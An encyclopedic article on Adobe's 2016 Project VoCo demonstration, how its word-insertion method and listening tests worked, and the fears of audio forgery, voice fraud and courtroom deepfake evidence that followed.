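# Adobe's Project VoCo: the 2016 voice-editing demonstration and the fears of audio forgery it raised

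## What Adobe showed in November 2016

Project VoCo was a research prototype for editing recorded speech through its written transcript. A user typed a word that the speaker had not said, and the software inserted it into the recording in the speaker's voice. Researchers at Princeton University and Adobe built it. Adobe demonstrated it at its yearly conference, Adobe MAX, in San Diego in the first week of November 2016, but never sold it.

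Speech researchers still use VoCo as an early point of comparison. *Speech Editing* (2024) describes EditSpeech, a 2021 system, as an improvement on it, and *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) cites the VoCo paper. Journalists return to the stage demonstration when they write about forged recordings. Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019), a radio documentary on fabricated audio and video, begins with it, and IEEE Spectrum's article on the same danger, *Forging Voices and Faces*, mentions VoCo. The video of the demonstration had more than a million views on YouTube by 2017, when Princeton Info published *Say Again?*, an interview with the researchers.

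### The session and the people

Adobe showed VoCo in Sneaks, the session at MAX where staff and interns present experimental work that may never become a product. Two projects from the 2014 session, Project Animal and Defog, had since become the features Character Animator and Dehaze, according to Digital Trends' *Adobe engineers show off 11 projects they're building behind the scenes*. But Fstoppers' *Adobe Sneaks* noted that plenty of projects that had looked ready a year earlier had still not come out. Kiersten Olsen, an Adobe spokesperson, said the company might or might not release VoCo and had announced no date, according to Archer News' *"Magic" voice editor stirs concern over possible voice fraud & trickery*.

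The presenter, Zeyu Jin, was a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton. His Adobe Research biography, *Zeyu Jin*, lists three internships at the company between 2015 and 2017. The work started at Princeton, and Jin told the visual-effects site fxguide, in *What sorcery is this?*, that it used no existing Adobe technology. His adviser, Adam Finkelstein, wanted such a tool because he often recorded narration for videos and later wished he had worded something differently. A re-recorded sentence never quite matched the rest, because the microphone settings and the room had changed a little.

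Three scientists at Adobe Research, Gautham Mysore, Stephen DiVerdi and Jingwan Lu, worked with the Princeton researchers. *Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017) reported that Princeton's Project X Fund, which gives seed money to speculative engineering projects, paid for the university's part. The name VoCo comes from "voice conversion", the method's central technique.

Kim Chambers, an Adobe employee, and the comedian Jordan Peele hosted the 2016 session from lifeguard chairs on a beach-themed stage. Peele was known for the sketch show *Key & Peele*, and Jin had built his demonstration around that.

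### The demonstration, edit by edit

Jin used a recording of Keegan-Michael Key, Peele's partner in the show, telling Peele how he reacted to the news of an Emmy nomination. Key says he jumped on the bed, and then "I kissed my dogs and my wife in that order". Press accounts differ slightly on the wording of this sentence and of the edits, so the versions here follow Radiolab's transcript of the stage recording.

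Jin clicked a button, and a transcript of the sentence appeared on the screen. As an example, he imagined that Key wanted to send the audio to his wife. He copied the word "wife", pasted it in front of "dogs" and pressed play. The software played "And I kiss my wife and my dogs." The audience cheered, although the new sentence used only words from the original.

"We can actually type something that's not here," Jin said. He said that Key had really kissed Jordan Peele that day, and replaced "my wife" with "Jordan", a name Key does not say anywhere in the clip. The software then played "And I kissed Jordan and my dogs."

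For the last edit, Jin changed a short phrase instead of a single word. He deleted "my dogs" and typed "three times", and the loudspeakers played "And I kiss Jordan three times."

Peele had already left his chair after hearing his own name. He stamped around the stage, shouting that Jin was a witch and then a demon, and Jin cheerfully agreed that he was magic. Peele was mostly clowning, but Archer News recorded a more serious remark: "You could get into big trouble for something like this." Jin answered that the team was also researching watermarks and ways to detect the edits.

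The differences between press accounts are mostly small. Vice's *After 20 Minutes of Listening, New Adobe Tool Can Make You Say Anything* gives Key one dog and has him talk about "making out" with Peele, which is more than Jin typed. ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone's mouth* describes a preview for journalists before the session, where Jin had to correct a first attempt that had Key kissing "my wife, and my wife". The mistake appears to have been in the text edit rather than the synthesis, since the audio matched the edited transcript.

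### Moving words and making words

Moving "wife" in front of "dogs" required no new technology. Transcript-based editors, which let a user change a recording by editing its written transcript instead of its waveform (the graph of the sound signal), had existed for more than a decade. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017), the paper that describes the system, cites a voicemail editor from 2004 and an editor for audio stories from 2013. Both let users copy and paste words in the text and made the matching changes in the sound. VoCo's cut, copy and paste functions came from the 2013 program.

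Editors did the same thing without a transcript. In Six Colors' *Adobe's VoCo*, a podcast editor described moving words around many times to smooth a transition, and added, "Nobody notices." A cut can also reverse what someone meant, and in his interview with Emery, Finkelstein gave the example of removing the word "not".

When Jin typed "Jordan", VoCo supplied a word missing from the recording, which earlier transcript editors could not do. An audio engineer could already make such a word by hand, by finding bits of sound in the recording and splicing them together, but Finkelstein described this as a "painstaking trial and error process". VoCo automated it. Jin's demonstration showed that forging a word might soon take a few keystrokes and no skill.

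VoCo combined two older techniques, text-to-speech (TTS) and voice conversion. TTS turns typed text into spoken audio, usually in one of a few stock voices. Voice conversion makes speech in one voice sound as if another voice had spoken it. VoCo first produced the typed word in a stock voice and then converted it to the voice in the recording.

The result was a limited form of voice cloning, the production of new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Jin and colleagues claimed only that it could produce a word or short phrase. In 2017, Finkelstein told Princeton Info that anything longer started to sound awkward and that even a short word did not always work. Several journalists described something much broader. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) said that VoCo could make a speaker "say anything", and fxguide wrote of whole new sentences.

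People at the time compared VoCo to Photoshop, and Stewart reported in *Adobe prototypes 'Photoshop for audio'* that Jin did so himself. Nobody at MAX would have called the altered clip a "deepfake", because that word, for synthetic or altered audio, image or video that passes for a record of a real person, dates from 2017.

On 8 September 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented another approach to synthetic speech, a neural network called WaveNet that generates a sound wave one sample at a time. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) reported that listeners rated its US English sentences 4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for human speech and 3.86 for Google's best existing system. VoCo had the narrower task of fitting a word into an existing recording. The version shown on stage used no deep learning, though Jin told fxguide that he expected deep learning to be the future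 of voice synthesis.

### Twenty minutes of speech, and its intended uses

VoCo needed about 20 minutes of the speaker's recorded speech before it could produce new words. Jin and colleagues later gave a range of 20 to 40 minutes, and Adobe recommended 40 for the best results. Jin and colleagues wrote that building a custom synthetic voice by the conventional methods of the time began with about 10 hours of recordings and took many hours of human annotation. An audiobook narrator or regular podcaster would already have 20 minutes of clean speech recorded.

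Adobe's official statement, which No Film School's *Is Adobe's Project VoCo the Photoshop for Audio?* (2016) printed on 4 November, described the intended customers as people who record voiceovers, dialogue and narration and then want to change or insert a few words, either to fix a mistake or to alter part of the story. Adobe's website gave the example of a client who asks for a last-minute change when the voiceover artist is already on a plane to Hawaii. On stage, Jin said VoCo was "really not for bad stuff" and mentioned audiobooks and podcasts as uses.

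Durin Gleaves, Adobe's product manager for audio, told Radiolab how VoCo could be used in film and television. If an actor said "shoe" while pointing at a boot, the production would normally bring the actor back to re-record the line, a practice known as ADR. The new line often stands out because the microphone or room is different or the actor has a cold. With VoCo, an editor would delete "shoe" and type "boot".

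All of these corrections are a word or a few words long, which is about as much as VoCo could produce. Jin hoped the underlying technique could do more. He told Emery about a man with a neurodegenerative disease who could speak only through a robotic-sounding device and wanted his young daughter to hear his real voice. That would require producing whole sentences, which the team was still working towards in 2017.

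### What the audience could not judge

Adobe chose the speaker, the clip and the words, and the audience heard three altered versions of one sentence. Listeners disagreed about even those few seconds of audio. AudioTechnology's *Is Project VoCo a Loco Idea?* (2016) called the edit "virtually undetectable". Engadget's *Adobe experiment slips new words into your voice recordings* (2016) described the results as imperfect but "surprisingly natural-sounding", and TechRadar's *Adobe has created Photoshop for your voice (sort of)* gave a similar assessment. The podcast editor at Six Colors heard "weird audio artifacts" in what was presumably a carefully chosen example. At the press preview, the writer for Fstoppers noticed slight trouble with particular sounds along the way but found the final sentence completely believable. A trained ear may explain some of the disagreement, but impressions of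 a single clip cannot show how often the software would succeed with other speakers or words.

The demonstration also left unclear whether VoCo had built the words "three", "times" and "Jordan" from smaller sounds or reused recordings of Key saying them. TechRadar explained that the software could reuse a word if it found one elsewhere in the recording, and otherwise built it from smaller sounds. Reusing a complete word is much easier than assembling one. When Jin offered to type something "not here", he meant that it was not in the sentence on the screen, but VoCo could draw on about 20 minutes of Key's speech, of which the audience heard only a few seconds. "Three" and "times" are common words, and Key might easily say "Jordan" in a conversation with Jordan Peele. One of the Radiolab hosts assumed that Key had never said any of the three words, and the programme's reporter, Simon Adler,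 replied only that this was "exactly what the demo claims".

Jin gave no success rate on stage and did not compare VoCo with other methods. He and his colleagues published their listening tests in July 2017, along with a full account of how VoCo assembled a word.

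## How VoCo made a new word, and how well it worked

The version of VoCo shown on stage relied mostly on "mathematical optimization and phonetic analysis" rather than deep learning, Jin told fxguide. VoCo assembled a new word from very short pieces of the speaker's own recordings, using optimization to search for the pieces that fitted together best. Jin and colleagues presented the method at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, in the summer of 2017.

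### From a typed word to a spoken one

VoCo started with a recording and its transcript. It converted the transcript into phonemes, the speech sounds that make up words, and located each phoneme in the recording. Earlier transcript editors used this same step, called forced alignment, to cut and paste whole words.

To find a stock TTS voice that resembled the speaker, VoCo then generated a few sentences of the narration in several voices and measured how much each differed from the real recording. It used mel-cepstral distortion, which compares the spectra of two sounds, or how their energy is spread across low and high frequencies. VoCo generated the rest of the transcript in the closest voice. It then had the same text in two voices and could work out which sounds in one corresponded to which in the other. Without a synthetic voice, a second person would have had to read out everything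 the speaker had said.

When a user typed a new word, the stock voice pronounced it. According to Emery, it generated the whole sentence, because a word's emphasis and intonation depend on its position. VoCo then searched the real recording for pieces of speech that resembled the synthetic word, which Jin and colleagues call the query. It joined those pieces and faded the ends of the new word into the audio on either side.

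Most voice conversion systems of the time reduced speech to a set of measurements, changed the measurements and generated new sound from them, which left the voice slightly muffled. A listener may not mind this in a whole sentence, but it stands out when one muffled word sits between two real ones. VoCo avoided this muffling by using only recorded sound, but a click or a jump in pitch where the pieces joined could reveal the edit.

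### What VoCo took from CUTE

The search came from *CUTE* (Jin, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2016), an earlier program by the same five researchers. CUTE divided both voices into frames, which are slices of sound 25 milliseconds long. For each frame of the query, it picked one frame of the speaker's voice, to minimize both the difference between the chosen frame and the query and the roughness of the change from one chosen frame to the next.

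CUTE gave no penalty for continuing to the next frame of the original recording. It multiplied the roughness by 2 if it skipped or repeated a frame, and by 10 if it jumped to another part of the recording. It reduced the penalty for joins in silence or in noisy consonants, where they are harder to hear. These rules favoured long, unbroken stretches of real speech.

CUTE first narrowed the search with triphones instead of comparing every frame with every other. A triphone is a phoneme together with the sounds immediately before and after it, which affect how a person pronounces it. The word "user", for example, has four phonemes, roughly "y", "oo", "z" and "er", and the triphone for its "z" is "oo-z-er". CUTE looked for frames from the same triphone. If it found too few, it accepted frames that matched only two of the three phonemes, and then frames that matched only the central one.

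In 1,520 comparisons, listeners preferred CUTE to two earlier methods that also stitched recordings together. But it was slow at inserting words whenever a triphone was missing, because it then accepted looser matches, which produced a very large pool of candidates. It smoothed the joins inside a word but not those between the new word and its neighbours. It also worked less well when the speaker and the stock voice had different accents.

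VoCo dealt with accents through what Jin and colleagues call exchangeable triphones. Some came from a pronouncing dictionary, which lists two pronunciations of "this" with slightly different vowels, so VoCo accepted either in place of the other. It found more by comparing the stock voice and the speaker reading the same text. If the stock voice regularly used one vowel where the speaker used another, VoCo treated the two vowels as interchangeable for that speaker. These substitutions also made even a short recording more likely to contain a usable match.

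Before comparing individual frames, VoCo also looked for sequences of recorded phonemes for each word that needed the fewest breaks and whose neighbouring sounds matched. It kept only the sequences that tied for best, so the frame-by-frame search had far fewer candidates.

### The range-selection cost

For that detailed search, VoCo replaced CUTE's choice of single frames with "range selection". It chose where each stretch of recorded speech should start and end, and allowed at most two stretches for any one phoneme. The best choice was the one with the lowest total cost:

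Total cost = Σ [α·S(qᵢ, Rᵢ) + β·L(qᵢ, Rᵢ)] + Σ Cᵢ + Σ Dᵢ

The letter i counts through the phonemes of the new word, and Σ means that the costs are added up over them. The other symbols have these meanings:

- qᵢ is phoneme number i as the stock voice pronounced it.
- Rᵢ is the stretch of real speech, or the pair of stretches, that VoCo is considering for that phoneme.
- S is the difference in sound between qᵢ and Rᵢ, measured by mel-cepstral distortion.
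- L is the difference in length. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths, so it is zero when they are equal.
- Cᵢ is the cost of a join inside the phoneme. It is zero if the phoneme comes from a single stretch.
- Dᵢ is the cost of moving from the previous phoneme to this one, so its sum starts at the second phoneme. It is zero if the two sounds already followed each other in the recording.
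- α and β are weights for sound and length. Jin and colleagues found that α = 1 and β = 6 were most likely to give good results.

S and L are on different scales, so the weights do not mean that length mattered six times as much as sound. Both C and D measure how much the sound changes across a join.

VoCo found the lowest total by dynamic programming, which works through the word in order and keeps only the way of reaching each point that has the lowest total so far. Range selection was faster than CUTE's search by a factor of about the number of frames in a phoneme, so VoCo could run it many times with different weights. A higher α kept the word closer to the stock voice's pitch and tone but made rough joins more likely. The user could listen to several versions and pick one.

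A user with audio skills could also move the joins or adjust the pitch, loudness and length of each piece. Another option was to say the word into a microphone for VoCo to copy the timing and pitch.

### "Purchase", "prophet" and "poison"

Jin and colleagues asked VoCo for the word "purchase" with silence on both sides. The speaker had said "purchase" several times, but always running into other words, so none of those recordings would have started and stopped cleanly. VoCo built the word from three other words instead:

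- The opening "pur" came from "pursue", which the speaker had said after a silence.
- The middle came from "speeches", which contains the "ch" sound.
- The ending came from "this", which the speaker had said before a silence.

The vowel after "ch" leads into a "z" sound in "speeches" and an "s" sound in "purchase". VoCo could still use the vowel because it treated the two triphones as exchangeable.

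For "prophet", VoCo simply used a recording of "profit", which sounds the same and needed no joins.

The researchers also tried "poison" in the phrase "the poison of the strange vegetation". One version was a single piece taken from "poisonous". Another used three pieces, taken from "poisonous", "is" and "is in". The three-piece version had the most joins, yet the researchers thought it sounded the most natural in the sentence. Fewer joins usually helped, but the formula for choosing between versions did not always pick the one a person would prefer, so offering the user a choice was useful.

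### The listening tests

For their two main tests, Jin and colleagues used four voices, two male and two female, from CMU Arctic, a public collection of studio recordings made for speech research. VoCo had 40 minutes of speech from each. The researchers took 44 other sentences per voice, removed one word from each and had VoCo regenerate it in place. They did the same with CUTE and with the unconverted stock voice, and included the untouched recordings. Princeton University put the recordings online.

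The listeners were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the rating test, the researchers told them that a computer had restored one damaged word in each sentence and asked them to score the result from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The researchers kept 365 of 400 sessions, discarding those in which the listener failed an attention check. The words VoCo made automatically averaged above 4, the score for "perceptible but not annoying". CUTE's words averaged in the "fair" range, and untouched recordings scored highest.

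The identification test is more relevant to forgery. Listeners heard a sentence that might contain one edited word and had to say whether it was original. The researchers kept 391 of 440 sessions. The figures below are the percentages of judgments in which listeners called the sentence original.

| Method | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 43% | 53% |
| VoCo, automatic | 57% | 68% |
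| VoCo, after manual editing | 71% | 76% |

Emery's statement that people mistook automatic edits for real recordings "more than 60 percent of the time" matches the average of the two automatic figures. Jin and colleagues suggest that male voices did better because they tend to sound noisier, and the noise hides the joins. Their finding that extra joins hurt the female voices much more than the male ones supports this.

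The paper concludes that VoCo's words were "more often than not" indistinguishable from the speaker's voice. But a score above 50% does not establish that, because listeners who could not tell the difference would call edited sentences original as often as untouched ones. The paper shows the rate for untouched recordings only in a bar chart, without giving the number.

Each session included eight attention-check sentences, four untouched and four badly edited, and the researchers kept only listeners who made no more than one mistake. Each of those listeners therefore accepted at least three of the four untouched sentences, or 75%. If they accepted untouched test sentences about as often, they accepted the automatic edits noticeably less often than real speech. The manual edits may have come close to passing as real, but if listeners accepted nearly all the untouched sentences, a clear gap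 remained.

Jin and colleagues point out that their test was harder on VoCo than ordinary listening would be, since the listeners knew a word might be fake. Other features of the test made it easier. VoCo put back the word the speaker had said, so nothing in the meaning of the sentence could raise suspicion. The researchers did the manual editing themselves and used it on 82 of the 176 sentences, wherever it improved the result. The speakers were also reading prepared sentences in a studio, so the test did not cover noisy recordings, emotional speech or people talking over one another.

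### VoCo against two audio engineers

Jin and colleagues also compared VoCo with two experts who built words by hand. One used Audacity, a free audio editor, and the other used Adobe Audition. Each had to make the words "mentioned", "director", "benefit" and "television" from 80 seconds of speech that the researchers had chosen because it contained the necessary sounds.

One expert took 15 to 27 minutes per word and the other took 30 to 36. VoCo needed about a minute to process the recording and then less than a second per word. In 48 valid rating sessions, listeners gave VoCo a higher average score than either expert on all four words.

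Finkelstein told Emery that VoCo's results "typically sound even better" than those of audio experts. A test with four words and two experts is little evidence for "typically", but the difference in time is too large to be explained by the choice of words. The researchers also made the experts' task easier than usual by having them search only 80 seconds of speech, when an engineer would normally have to search tens of minutes.

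### Why VoCo stopped at short phrases

VoCo took its prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, from the stock voice. Stock voices sounded unnatural over longer stretches, so VoCo's speech did too.

Longer passages also needed more joins. In his 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Speech Synthesis for Text-Based Editing of Audio Narration*, Jin explained that quality fell as the number of pieces rose, so the method did not extend to long sentences. Even a long recording might lack a particular triphone, or contain it only at the wrong pitch or speed. Errors in locating the phonemes could also lead VoCo to choose the wrong piece.

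Another weakness was the measure of similarity, mel-cepstral distortion. In the CUTE experiments, CUTE's speech had scored about 1 decibel worse on this measure than a rival method's, although listeners preferred CUTE. VoCo still used the measure to choose its stock voice and to calculate S. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that their cost formula did not agree well with human hearing.

A short recording has too few triphones, which helps explain why Adobe recommended 40 minutes of speech, although VoCo could work with 20. The main listening tests used 40 minutes, so a voice built from 20 may score lower.

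The expert comparison shows that the length of a recording was only a rough guide. Eighty seconds were enough when they contained the right sounds, but a user who wanted to type any word would need much more. TechRadar reported that Adobe hoped to reduce the 20 minutes. In April 2017, before the VoCo paper came out, the Montreal company Lyrebird said it could copy a voice from one minute of audio (The Next Web, *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute*, 2017).

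### The move to neural networks

In his dissertation, Jin replaced the stitching method with a new system, Deep-VoCo. It still began with a stock voice but used two neural networks to convert it. One network, TimbreNet, changed the measured qualities of the stock voice into those of the speaker. The other, FFTNet, generated the sound wave one sample at a time, as WaveNet did, but fast enough to run in real time on a laptop. Deep-VoCo generated the whole sentence, cut out the new word and inserted it into the recording.

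Jin tested Deep-VoCo on one male and one female voice from CMU Arctic. Listeners judged its words original more than 70% of the time without manual editing, and rated them 4.3 on average. The small clicks disappeared because its words no longer contained joins, and the female voice now did about as well as the male one. But the networks took about 15 hours to train on a graphics processor, whereas VoCo could prepare an hour of speech in about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. Deep-VoCo also still copied its prosody from the stock voice, so the main problem with long sentences remained.

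Later researchers trained neural networks to edit speech directly. *Speech examples of "EditSpeech"*, the project page for a 2021 system, includes samples of insertions, replacements and deletions in English and Chinese. It compares EditSpeech with other systems on insertions and replacements but not on deletions, where the difference between systems was too small to notice.

A more recent system, *RephraseTTS* (Matiyali, Shrivastava and Sharma, 2025), inserts speech into a recording using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads the complete transcript and estimates how long the new passage should be from the text and the speaker's tempo. It also keeps the prosody of the existing recording, which VoCo could not do because it relied on a stock voice. In the paper's experiments and user study, RephraseTTS outperformed systems based on an existing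 text-to-speech method. How much it improves on VoCo is harder to judge because, as *Speech Editing* notes, listeners' average ratings are not comparable between papers.

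## What people feared, and what has happened since

On 7 November 2016, a few days after the demonstration, the BBC published an article on VoCo with "concern" in its headline. Eddy Borges Rey, who taught media and technology at the University of Stirling, said in the article that he was "horrified by the development". He said it would make digital recordings harder for lawyers and journalists to use as evidence, remarks that The Register repeated two days later. Steven Murdoch, a cybersecurity expert at University College London, asked whether VoCo could fool security systems that identify people by voice.

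Borges Rey also predicted that VoCo would cause the same legal trouble as Photoshop, which had faced a backlash after advertisers misused it, according to HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words*. That prediction depended on Adobe selling VoCo, which it never did. People may start to doubt recordings as soon as they know such editing is possible, so his point about evidence did not require a sale.

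### False quotations and propaganda

Nick Bilton, who writes about technology for Vanity Fair, told Radiolab that after watching the demonstration he imagined a fake conversation in which Vladimir Putin and Paul Manafort, once Donald Trump's campaign chairman, discussed getting Trump into the White House. In an article quoted by Boing Boing (2017), Bilton wrote that VoCo needed ten to 20 minutes of speech and that the result did not sound "even remotely computer-generated".

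VoCo was limited to words and short phrases, so it could not have produced that conversation. But a forger can create a false quotation by changing one word in a real speech, such as a name or a number, and VoCo was built to make edits of that size.

On 22 December 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a broader prediction in *The Future of Faking Audio and Video*, published on Schneier on Security. He wrote that fakes would become easier to make and harder to detect, and that this would make propaganda easier. He added, "I don't have a good solution for this." Schneier was commenting on an article in The Verge and did not mention VoCo, though one of his readers brought it up half an hour later. VoCo's limits do not count against his prediction, because it concerned the general direction of the technology.

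Radiolab tried to find out how close the danger was by making a fake of its own. Simon Adler asked Adobe's Durin Gleaves what he could do with VoCo if he got hold of it. Gleaves, who did not have a copy himself, replied, "Well, right now nothing, because we haven't shared it with anybody."

Adler turned to CereProc, a speech synthesis company in Edinburgh, which had built a synthetic version of George W. Bush's voice from about six hours of his weekly addresses. CereProc's software produced a conversation in which Bush told Barack Obama a knock-knock joke. The programme's two hosts thought it sounded terrible. The team then took a real talk by Obama, replaced a few words and added a manipulated video of his face. This time one of the hosts was "genuinely spooked". The hosts knew that both clips were fake, so this did not properly test whether people would be fooled. Still, it supports the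 idea that a few false words in a real speech were a more realistic threat at the time than an invented conversation.

Cloned voices have since been used in politics. Addicting Info's *AI deepfakes and elections* recounts that in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned that criminals were cloning candidates' voices. According to Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, their schemes included fake political fundraising committees, campaign investment pools and voter registration pages. These criminals were after money and personal data, whereas Bilton and Schneier had worried about propaganda.

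Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 235 election-related deepfake incidents in news reports from 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. Gibson (2026) reported in *Surge in election-related deepfakes* that the earliest cases aimed at voters appeared in India and the United States in 2020. The count is not limited to voices and depends on what the press noticed, so it is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. It also does not measure whether any of the fakes changed votes.

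Bilton also warned that people could dismiss real recordings as fake. His example was the *Access Hollywood* tape, released a month before the VoCo demonstration, in which Trump boasts about grabbing women. Viewers hear Trump but do not see him for most of the tape, and Bilton was sure that he would have called the audio fake if the technology had existed. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, a computer scientist who worked on animating faces in video, was more hopeful. She told Radiolab that people would become more sceptical once they knew such tools existed, though a sceptical public may also disbelieve genuine recordings. Ten years later, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts had the same worry about AI-generated campaign advertisements.

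Expert checking is slow. Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who examined suspicious pictures for news organisations, told Radiolab that experts could probably catch 75% of fakes made by the best forgers. But each image would take half a day to a day, and newsrooms sometimes allowed 20 minutes. The 75% figure was a guess, and it applied to images, not sound.

### Telephone fraud and voiceprints

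Matt Lewis of the cybersecurity company NCC Group was more concerned about private individuals. He told Archer News that attackers might pose as a victim's friends or relatives to get secret information or pressure the victim into doing something.

VoCo was poorly suited to this kind of fraud because it needed at least 20 minutes of the relative's speech and could not hold a conversation. At most, a criminal could have altered a few words of an existing recording and played it over the phone. An expert interviewed by Scientific American for an early article on AI voice imitation thought convincing real-time imitation was still a few years away. The FBI's 2026 warning shows that criminals now use cloned voices for fraud, although it concerns the voices of candidates rather than relatives.

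Murdoch was concerned about voiceprints, the stored measurements of a person's voice that some banks use to identify customers by phone. He told the BBC that the makers of these systems said VoCo would not trick their products, because the software looks for different things than a human listener does. "But the only way to find out is to test them," he said.

The companies were right that a voice that fools people may not fool a machine. Jin and colleagues tested VoCo only on human listeners, so their results do not show whether it could fool a machine. A machine could also have been easier to fool than a person, because VoCo made its words from the speaker's own recorded sounds, and many of the qualities that a voiceprint measures would have been genuine. On the other hand, software might have detected joins that people missed.

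Outsiders could not run the test Murdoch wanted because Adobe had not shared VoCo with anyone. Even if banks' checks had withstood VoCo, they might still have failed against later systems, which generate new sound instead of rearranging recordings. Banks would have to test their checks again as the technology changed.

### Recordings as evidence in court

Nicholas Mirra, a lawyer in Virginia, made the most detailed legal argument about VoCo. In *Putting Words in Your Mouth* (2018), he argued that the US Federal Rules of Evidence made it too easy to get a forged recording admitted at trial.

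Rule 901 requires a party offering evidence to support its claim about what the evidence is. For a voice recording, the party can call a witness who recognises the speaker's voice. The judge needs only enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the recording is genuine, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. Mirra cited *United States v. Basey*, a 1979 case in which a federal appeals court accepted a drug agent's identification of a voice on recorded calls, together with other evidence.

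Mirra saw a weakness in relying on a witness to recognise a voice, because this shows who is speaking but not whether the person said those words. If the recording had been edited with VoCo, the witness could truthfully identify the defendant's voice even though the crucial word was false. He thought the defendant would then have great difficulty explaining the recording to a jury.

This part of his argument does not depend on how good VoCo was, since a skilled editor with a razor blade and tape could create the same problem. But he understates a defendant's other protections. The defence can question whoever made the recording and ask who has handled it since. VoCo also altered existing recordings, so the original might still exist, and comparing the two would reveal the change.

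Mirra overestimated the software. He wrote that it needed a ten-minute sample, could turn anything the user typed into the target's speech, and would leave juries unable to tell forged speech from real speech. He also expected Adobe to release VoCo "in the near future". His sources for its abilities were Adobe's video of the demonstration, an article in The Verge and a video by Finkelstein. The published system was reliable only for words and short phrases, and listeners often noticed its edits.

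### Mirra's proposal and the risk of false alarms

Mirra considered requiring an expert to examine the metadata of every voice recording. Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when someone created or changed it. He rejected the idea because it would slow trials and many criminal defendants could not afford an expert.

Mirra proposed instead that Rule 901 apply as before unless the opposing party showed that tampering was plausible. In that case, an expert would have to testify that nobody had altered the recording, and the testimony would have to meet the *Daubert* standard, the federal test of whether expert evidence is reliable. He acknowledged that even people with moderate technical skill can change metadata, so his proposal relied on a kind of evidence that a competent forger could also fake.

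One objection is that anyone confronted with a damaging recording would claim it was forged. Mirra answered that people could say the same of photographs because of Photoshop, yet they rarely seemed to. Two of Schneier's readers had already argued about this in 2016. One thought a defendant could get a recording thrown out just by raising a reasonable doubt about it. The other replied that judges would usually find it more reasonable to believe a recording than to suppose someone had gone to the trouble of faking it.

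The second reader's argument and Mirra's threshold both become weaker as faking gets easier. In 2018, a defendant might have had to explain how an opponent got hold of unusual software. Now that voice cloning is widely available, tampering is plausible in almost any case. If "plausible" only means "possible", his rule would require an expert nearly every time, which is the burden he wanted to avoid.

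So far, courts appear to want more than a bare accusation that evidence is fake. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed 931 judges and released the results in March 2026. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reported that an unsupported "deepfake" objection would fail in most federal courtrooms. In the 2025 case *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes new guidance that Canadian judges should neither accept such claims just because the technology exists nor dismiss them without consideration.

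### Draft Rule 901(c) and proposed Rule 707

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a rule with a threshold close to Mirra's. Under draft Rule 901(c), described in the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the party challenging an item would first have to provide enough evidence to support a finding that it was a deepfake. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine.

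This test is stricter than Mirra's because a defendant could not rely on the general availability of voice cloning and would need evidence about the particular recording. It would deal with most unfounded claims of forgery, but it is hard on an honest defendant who knows a recording is fake and has little except a denial to prove it.

The committee has not approved the draft. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that in 2025 the committee decided to keep the text in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose. One reason for waiting was the lack of cases. A committee memorandum from November 2025 found no reported decision discussing a deepfake offered as evidence, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026).

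Proposed Rule 707 would instead cover evidence that everyone acknowledges came from AI, such as a program's judgment of how similar two works of art are, when no expert testifies about it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised version under which the party offering such evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. The rule would not cover a forged recording presented as real, but it would probably cover the output of an automated deepfake detector if a party offered it without an expert.

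Neither proposal was close to becoming law in 2026. On 7 May, the committee declined to recommend Rule 707 and put off both questions for further study. It planned an October symposium where lawyers and technologists would discuss whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

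Forgeries may be more common than the few reported cases suggest, since a successful one would not appear in the record as a forgery. The committee learned of one case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant in Texas who gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstruction of justice.

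Nobody has shown that the informant used AI, so a rule limited to deepfakes might not have applied. A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment either, because the rules on authenticating evidence do not apply to grand juries. Mirra had also written that a grand jury might compare a forged recording with a sample of the defendant's voice and indict because the two sounded alike.

Mirra was also early to question the assumption that jurors can recognise a fake by listening. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, three legal scholars at Florida State University, have since challenged it for synthetic media in general, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*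 (2026) noted that few cases were known.

### How VoCo became an early warning about deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. A Reddit forum for these videos opened on 2 November 2017, according to Anderson, almost exactly a year after Adobe showed VoCo. The videos used neural networks to swap faces and had no technical connection with VoCo.

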